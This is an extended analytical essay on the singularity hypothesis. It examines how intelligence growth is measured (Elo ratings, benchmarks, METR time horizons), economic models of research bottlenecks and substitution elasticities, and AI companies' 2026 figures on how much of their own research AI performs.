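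An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. A cardinal scale also shows how far apart things are, but this isn't always enough to make percentages meaningful. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit and about 3.5% in kelvins. Only the last percentage has a physical meaning, because only the kelvin scale starts at a true zero.

Growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises, so a claim that growth in intelligence is accelerating needs a scale with a true zero. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, mostly just rank systems. A system that answers 80% of the questions is better than one that answers 40%, but whether it is twice as intelligent depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

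Two sets of benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still give different rates of improvement. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. When he removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is two thirds the size of the price fall he was trying to measure.

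A formal definition of intelligence wouldn't necessarily help defenders. Hutter's preferred definition measures how well an agent achieves its goals, averaged over all possible environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows where people fall on this scale, but if they score above 0.01, the hundredfold rise that Loosemore and Goertzel set as a minimum is impossible. Thorstad suggests another option, the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, a system that gained its skills from far more training data may not have become more intelligent.

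### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Elo ratings have an exact meaning, so they are a good test case. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$\text{odds that A beats B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every ten years. (Chess programs gained an average of 376 per decade between 1957 and 2019.)

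| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games. Progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, which grow about 26% a year. The expected score rises 41 percentage points in the first decade, 8 in the second and less than 1 in the third, so by that measure progress has almost stopped.

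Ord uses Elo ratings to make this point. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A headline could therefore describe the same progress in chess AI as linear or exponential. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that Walsh made the same objection to the singularity hypothesis in 2016, but they found his arguments as a whole "far from conclusive".

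The results for chess and Go look different in terms of strength. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by $10^{242/400}$, or about 4. Ten times the computing power therefore makes a chess program four times as strong, and Go is almost the same:

$$\text{strength} \propto (\text{computing power})^{0.6}$$

Strength does grow more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad claims. But he is wrong to infer that if intelligence grows "sublinearly" in computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would need faster than exponential growth in computing. That would be true if intelligence rose with the logarithm of computing power. If strength grows as the 0.6 power of computing, which is also sublinear, doubling it every year takes slightly more than three times as much computing each year, which is a large increase but still exponential growth.

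Thompson and colleagues also estimate a power for chess and get 0.05, because they take the logarithm of the Elo rating itself. This number means very little, since adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the estimate without changing the predicted result of any game.

### 33 million times more intelligent

Thorstad's other argument starts from the 33-million-fold rise in transistor counts between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become more intelligent by the same factor, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He asks anyone who accepts that conclusion to say what they mean by intelligence, and to explain why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportionate ability to design AI, or the "godlike powers" that people attribute to a superintelligence.

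This is a fair demand, and Go shows why. AlphaGo Zero (2017) had a rating of 5,135, while Thompson and colleagues give the human champion, Shin Jinseo, 3,800. That 1,335-point gap implies odds of about 2,200 to 1 in the program's favor. By this measure, a machine has been more than a thousand times better than the best human at Go for years, without any break in human history. (By the same calculation, the chess program Stockfish is about 46 times as strong as Magnus Carlsen at his peak.) Depending on the scale, a thousandfold rise in "intelligence" could be momentous or could matter no more than it has in Go.

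However, the demand for a measure of intelligence applies to Thorstad too. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, but a figure of ten or a thousand is no easier to defend. Without any figure, the claim that intelligence grew more slowly than the number of transistors has no definite content either. The example does show that hardware and intelligence are different things. Walsh illustrated this with a dog that thinks faster and faster but still never beats a decent human at chess.

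### Singularities that depend on the measure

Some claims about growth still hold after a change of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If one goes to infinity at a particular date, so does the other, so a researcher can use either to look for a finite-time singularity.

Accelerating growth is less robust. Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% followed the curve $e^{0.05t^2}$. The curve's percentage growth rate keeps rising, but that of its logarithm, $0.05t^2$, keeps falling. The logarithm doubles between months 10 and 14, then takes until month 20 to double again.

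This is awkward for defenders of the singularity hypothesis. They claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate to far above the human level, and that pattern can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Growth to infinity survives a change of scale, but most of them don't expect it.

A measure of AI performance can become infinite even when the underlying improvement is steady. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of hour-long tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point each month. Its average working time between failures starts at 10 hours and rises to 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the time between failures is infinite. The curve is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, but reliability has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this with a "coordinate singularity" in physics, an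 infinity that disappears when one describes the same events in different coordinates.

The weather data can also produce a singularity. If the error of three-day forecasts kept falling at its past rate, it would reach zero in about 2065. Accuracy, defined as one divided by the error, would then rise along a hyperbola and reach infinity at that date. Hutter made a similar point about chess in 2012. If skill $I$ runs from 0 to a perfect 1 and a program reaches 1 at a definite date, the transformed measure $1/(1-I)$ goes to infinity, probably without any real explosion in intelligence.

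Measures can also be dissimilar because one is narrower than the other. Ord gives the example of effective compute. Even an unlimited amount of it might not make today's kind of AI good at work with no clear way to score the results, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers a computer can check.

### What this does to the two sides

Elo ratings and percentage scores can't show that intelligence grows slowly, so the sublinearity objection is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. The weather results are stronger evidence because they are measured in degrees, a unit not designed to rank forecasters. But the atmosphere is chaotic, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, however intelligent.

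The same reasoning weakens any claim that intelligence itself will grow hyperbolically. Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs a scale for intelligence and another for design ability for "proportionate" to have a meaning. Bostrom's worked example also needs a scale, because it sets the system's design effort equal to its intelligence.

The lack of a definition of intelligence is slightly worse for defenders of the singularity hypothesis than for Thorstad. His paper mainly argues that they have not supported their growth claims, and a claim about an undefined quantity is certainly unsupported. He can give up his fifth reason and keep that conclusion, but defenders have to replace intelligence with something they can measure.

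### Measuring research labour

One replacement is the amount of research that AI systems can do, measured in equivalent human researchers. This measure has a true zero, and doubling it means doubling the labour. Bostrom's equation also makes sense if $I$ stands for the design work the system supplies. Speed matters on this measure even if it isn't intelligence. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI system might think a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

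Davidson (2026) uses labour in this way in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the self-improvement loop into three links. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, brings more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which in turn raises the score.

The index's arbitrary units don't affect the result. If every score were multiplied by ten, each point would bring a tenth as much labour, but each unit of effort would bring ten times as many points, so labour would grow as before. Davidson thinks a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large rise in labour, which makes the first link stronger than he had expected. He is less sure about the second link, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the total effort.

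Labour is a limited measure of machine intelligence. As the discussion of growth models showed, perhaps no number of first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. Measuring intelligence by labour also changes the hypothesis, because a laboratory could have the extraordinary equivalent of ten million researchers without any of them being as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

### The cost of a benchmark score

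Another way to avoid measuring intelligence is to fix a level of performance and track its price, since dollars have a true zero. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, did this for the research group Epoch AI. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. By their comparison, this is six times the pace for computing power and four times the pace for DNA sequencing. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of about 47% every quarter.

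The rate depends a good deal on which score is held fixed. In Roodman and Bye's example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. The cost fell 750-fold, or about 80-fold a year, far above their average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year for different levels of performance. On two mathematics benchmarks, another group found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold.

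Prices fall much more slowly when measured in other ways. Zhu estimates that the posted price of AI services, adjusted for quality, roughly halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write much more text while working on a problem. These results are consistent with those of Roodman and Bye, who looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas a buyer who always wants the latest model may pay as much as before.

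The 13-fold figure is evidence that a fixed budget buys much more AI work of a given quality each year. A constant 13-fold increase each year is exponential growth, so by itself it isn't evidence that the growth rate is rising. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the best systems are improving.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws link the resources used to train a language model to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss falls as a power law in computing power, data or model size. The exponent is small; if it is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. Thorstad notes that this relationship is well short of hyperbolic growth and, on the leading estimates, also short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs.

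But loss has a scale problem too. It is an average of logarithms of probabilities, and we can't tell from an 11% fall which new tasks a model can do. Developers can use scaling laws to plan a training run, but the laws don't determine how fast useful abilities will grow.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) describes more computing power as "the key to AI progress", with better algorithms and more data also important. Developers now use the additional computing power to run models as well as train them, but the original scaling laws covered only training. According to Thorstad, even most researchers who work on scaling laws are sceptical of simply extending current trends.

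### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that uses whole tasks. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

In the original data, which METR (2026) later revised, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon is a reasonable candidate for what Thorstad had challenged defenders to find, a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth.

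Growth has gone from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold, but two rates aren't enough to show that the rate will keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear speed-up on several measures, apparently linked to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks more like a single step up in the growth rate than hyperbolic growth, though a series of such steps could produce a rising rate over time.

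Measuring progress by the time horizon still involves a choice of scale, even though hours have a true zero. If a system has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, a 27-fold rise in its horizon, from one hour to 27, less than doubles its success rate on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 97.5%. Ord considers the time horizon somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. He also notes that the horizon measures duration, so a longer one doesn't necessarily shorten the generation time, which would have to fall towards zero for a singularity.

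The tasks are another limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than real paid work. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR also doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability, though that horizon would matter more for unsupervised work. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

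Long tasks are also hard to make. Most of the tasks used for the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to keep building longer ones as the systems improved. A change in the trend can therefore come partly from a change in the tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, but the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks and are not strictly comparable.

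Automatic checks also favour the abilities that AI developers find easiest to train. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar result from that month. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

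## Bottlenecks in automated research

When AI systems can do most research tasks but not all of them, the remaining work can set the pace for everything else. Thorstad's third reason for doubt, that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, rests on a calculation that Thorstad credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a process takes ten hours, and engineers can speed up nine of those hours without limit but can do nothing about the tenth. The process will always take at least one hour, so it can run at most ten times faster. If the improvable part runs $s$ times faster, then

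$$\text{speed-up of the whole} = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

Making nine-tenths of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 5.3, and making that part a hundred times faster gives a factor of 9.2.

Thorstad applies the argument about bottlenecks to algorithms, whose components may already be close to the best achievable, and to hardware, which depends on mines, factories and power stations. He concludes that a fast and sustained intelligence explosion would have to overcome every major bottleneck.

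The arithmetic is correct, but it limits only how fast research can go, not how far it can eventually get. A tenfold speed-up would also meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

### When the slow part shrinks

The limit of ten holds only while the slow part stays at one-tenth. If AI takes over half of the remaining work, the limit rises to 20, and if people are left with 1% of the original work, it rises to 100. Acceleration can therefore continue without AI taking over the last human task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. This is still demanding, since raising the limit to 10,000 would mean cutting the human share to one hour in ten thousand.

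Thorstad's calculation also assumes that every piece of research needs the same tasks in the same proportions. Laboratories can sometimes change these proportions. For example, a laboratory that is short of human judgement could run many more automated analyses and ask people to look only at the most promising results.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At $\sigma = 0$, the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio. Below 1, they are complements, and if the supply of one is fixed, adding more of the other can raise output only up to a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no such ceiling.

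Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI derives the ceiling for research tasks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, then

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks AI can do | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
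| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Thorstad's figure is for 90% automation and $\sigma = 0$. Moderate flexibility raises it more than thirtyfold. Tadepalli takes a baseline $\sigma$ of 0.61 from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, because nobody has estimated the value for AI research itself.

Evidence from other fields suggests that bottlenecks are strong. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones of the growth equation), cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Research inputs were complements in all of them, with a median $\sigma$ of about 0.5. Benjamin Jones's own example is from economics, where a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't sped up nearly as much, because economists still have to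 do all the other parts of their research.

Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Benjamin Jones also expects the effect of AI to differ widely between fields, and thinks it could be enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest in particle physics or drug development. He calculates that if $\sigma = 0.5$ and machines account for a third of research spending, AI must take over about half of the tasks people now do before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however capable the AI is.

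AI research is hard to place on this range. Its products are software, but researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips.

### Computing power for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so if labour and computing power are complements, extra AI researchers will eventually have to wait for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion in that case. In the table, $\sigma$ describes how easily labour and computing power substitute for each other, and $\gamma$ is the weight of computing power in research. As before, $\lambda$ is the effect of adding researchers and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

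| Labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Complements ($\sigma < 1$) | $\beta < 0$ |
| In between ($\sigma = 1$) | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ |
| Substitutes ($\sigma > 1$) | $\lambda > \beta$ |

The condition for substitutes is the one from the growth models. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of two thirds, so they divided their estimates of $r$ by three, following the condition for $\sigma = 1$. The condition for complements requires ideas to get easier to find as research goes on, which almost nobody believes.

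To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies keep costs down. As computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more of it per employee, and the size of the increase depends on how well computing power replaces labour.

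When they counted all research computing power, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses six times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halves, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments must be used in fixed proportions.

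The two answers differ because leading models grew so quickly. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

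The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because this ratio is fixed, the number of large experiments is constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. That version's almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for it, because the figures for training computing power are on both sides of the equation.

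The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. With data only from 2020 onwards it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different calculation of computing prices it falls to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. (Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar.)

### How low the ceiling might be

Even if labour and computing power are complements, progress could become very fast before it met the ceiling. Tom Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He gives labour and computing power equal weight and calculates how much faster software could improve if AI labour were unlimited and the chips stayed the same:

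| $\sigma$ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Critics at Epoch AI took a value of about 0.7 for $\sigma$ from a study of US manufacturing. A value that low would stop an explosion almost at once. Davidson thinks the true value is probably between 0.83 and 1. He points out that economists usually estimate $\sigma$ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms have time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. And the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking.

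These are good reasons to distrust the figure from manufacturing, but they don't establish a higher one. Davidson's range depends mainly on his judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and suggests that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

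### Making experiments cheaper

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The two inputs grow in proportion, so $\sigma$ drops out of the calculation, and the condition for an explosion is again $\lambda > \beta$.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Better software doesn't allow more of them, since developers use the same improvements to train more powerful models. In its note, Forethought answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against fixed proportions for the world as a whole, but weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have acquired a growing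 share of the chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, suggests further workarounds. AI researchers could remove bugs before running an experiment, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. They could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

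The GPT-4 example is less helpful than it looks. If researchers can always learn what they need from experiments a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant factor like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. It is also easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than whether a new idea will work there, and some of the most valuable ideas, such as the transformer, bring only small gains at small scale.

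Training time is another possible bottleneck, but Eth and Davidson expect it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could finish each run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. New models could then follow each other more quickly, though each further cut in training time would use up efficiency gains that could have made the model better.

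In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, which would let us estimate $\sigma$ much more directly than company accounts do. Labour could evidently replace a good deal of computing power if researchers with a tenth of it made nearly as much progress, but not if their progress fell by nine-tenths. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most computing power to the projects and people they already think are best.

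Ho and Whitfill would also test how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, an explosion looks less likely, though AI systems might produce or filter the data themselves. A reader of the article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as its difficulty learning from few examples. Ho and Whitfill themselves don't expect experiments to resolve the whole dispute.

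### Tadepalli's two conditions

Unautomated tasks are a different bottleneck from scarce experiments, and Tadepalli asks whether AI is overcoming this bottleneck quickly enough. The model treats AI research as a large set of tasks that are complements. Capability is again the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

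Efficiency gains alone can't produce an explosion. They make AI labour on the automated tasks practically unlimited, but people still have to do the rest, as in Thorstad's example. Capability gains alone can't either, because they spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both to be above 1, meaning that each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the maximum research speed that the human-only tasks allow.

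The ceiling depends on the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI goes from doing 98% of the tasks to doing 99%, the share left for people halves. With $\sigma = 0.61$, that raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, then uses data on how people divide their working hours among tasks of different lengths to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more computing power.

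For efficiency, the calculation is simpler. AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms,

$$\text{efficiency returns} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
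|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

In 37% of the simulations, only capability improved fast enough. In 7%, only efficiency did, and in another 7%, neither did.

The capability result is the more direct reply to Thorstad. If the recipe is fixed, as in his example, then $\sigma = 0$, and capability returns are still about 1.35 with the other inputs at their best estimates. On these figures, the slow part of the work still shrinks fast enough to support acceleration.

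But the estimate relies on few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks used to fit the distribution took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. The latest horizons are longer than that, so the calculation already extends beyond its data. The last tasks to be automated may also be hard for reasons other than length, such as the judgement they require.

### The missing measurement

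The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of the rate, which differ by more than a factor of ten:

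| Basis of the estimate | Annual growth (log points) | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training computer vision models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

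Three of the four estimates would put the returns above 1, and the fourth would rule out an explosion. That estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who studied improvements that save more computing power in larger training runs. The researchers accounted for a roughly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The fourth estimate may understate the returns in a software explosion, since a design that works best at large scale would still bring its full benefit on the many chips companies already have. But the research shows that growth in computing power could account for much of the measured progress.

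The model also counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out computing power for training and experiments, although Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, scarce experiments could stop an explosion in many of the simulations that produced one. The omission also affects the estimate of returns, because Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff as research effort. Including the growth of spending on computing power raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8.

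The model also omits two possibilities that might each make an explosion more likely rather than less. It assumes that AI never takes over all research, and it does not separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any person could.

### Extraordinary or uncertain

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations use wide ranges for the inputs, and the best estimate for efficiency happens to lie close to the threshold. An even split is therefore expected and is not evidence for raising a low prior to one half.

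A very low prior on acceleration is harder to defend if AI already does much of the research. A critic who then gives acceleration a 1 in 1,000 chance must be almost certain that at least one condition for it fails. None of the measurements supports that much certainty, so the critic would need to show that efficiency progress is close to the lowest estimate, or that AI researchers can't get around the shortage of experiments.

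The same evidence gives much less support to the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. In the model, growth counts as an explosion if its rate keeps rising in the long run, however slowly. With returns of 1.07, ten doublings of cumulative research effort would raise the growth rate by only about 60%, which is far less acceleration than in Bostrom's example.

The long-run result also depends on constant elasticities, meaning that each percentage improvement in AI must keep producing the same percentage gain in efficiency and the same percentage cut in the human-only share. The price data that receive half the weight in the efficiency estimate run from April 2024 to November 2025. At the estimated rate, that period covers fewer than three doublings, while a thousandfold rise takes about ten. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change as some input becomes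 scarce, and note that a loop that sustains its own acceleration at one time may not do so forever.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence therefore still applies to the claim that machines will surpass us as we surpass mice. It applies much less to the claim that AI progress could accelerate for a while once AI does most of the research. Better figures on efficiency would help settle this narrower claim, and the companies that develop the leading models are best placed to provide them.

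## Evidence from AI laboratories and their researchers

In 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. The figures are large and have risen quickly, but most measure activity, while the singularity hypothesis is about how fast AI improves.

### What the companies count

The broadest figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed that companies report the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work that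 Claude led.

Going from under 1% to 26% takes at least 4.7 doublings, but two more would push the share past 100%, so this growth has to stop soon whatever happens to AI. The share also implies less speed than one might think. If it is a share of working time, then by the arithmetic of Thorstad's ten-hour example research runs at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, even if Claude does its part instantly. (The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.)

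According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI added up the hours that coding agents ran across its research organisation and converted them into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This measure counts an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end as much as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. Li and colleagues therefore treat OpenAI's numbers as operational indicators, not as measures of effective research labour or of $r$, the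 returns to research.

### Activity and results

Coding activity can grow much faster than finished work. For example, if each doubling of code increased finished work by about 19%, eight times as much code would produce only about 1.7 times as much finished work.

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It adds that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

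OpenAI reports similar limits. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures.

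Tests with a fixed goal give a better idea of what AI can contribute. After each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the result is not a reason to expect a 52-fold speed-up in training a leading model.

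In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

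Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestions to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

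### How much faster research has become

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR, which measures time horizons, showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative.

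A person who works four times as fast doesn't make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

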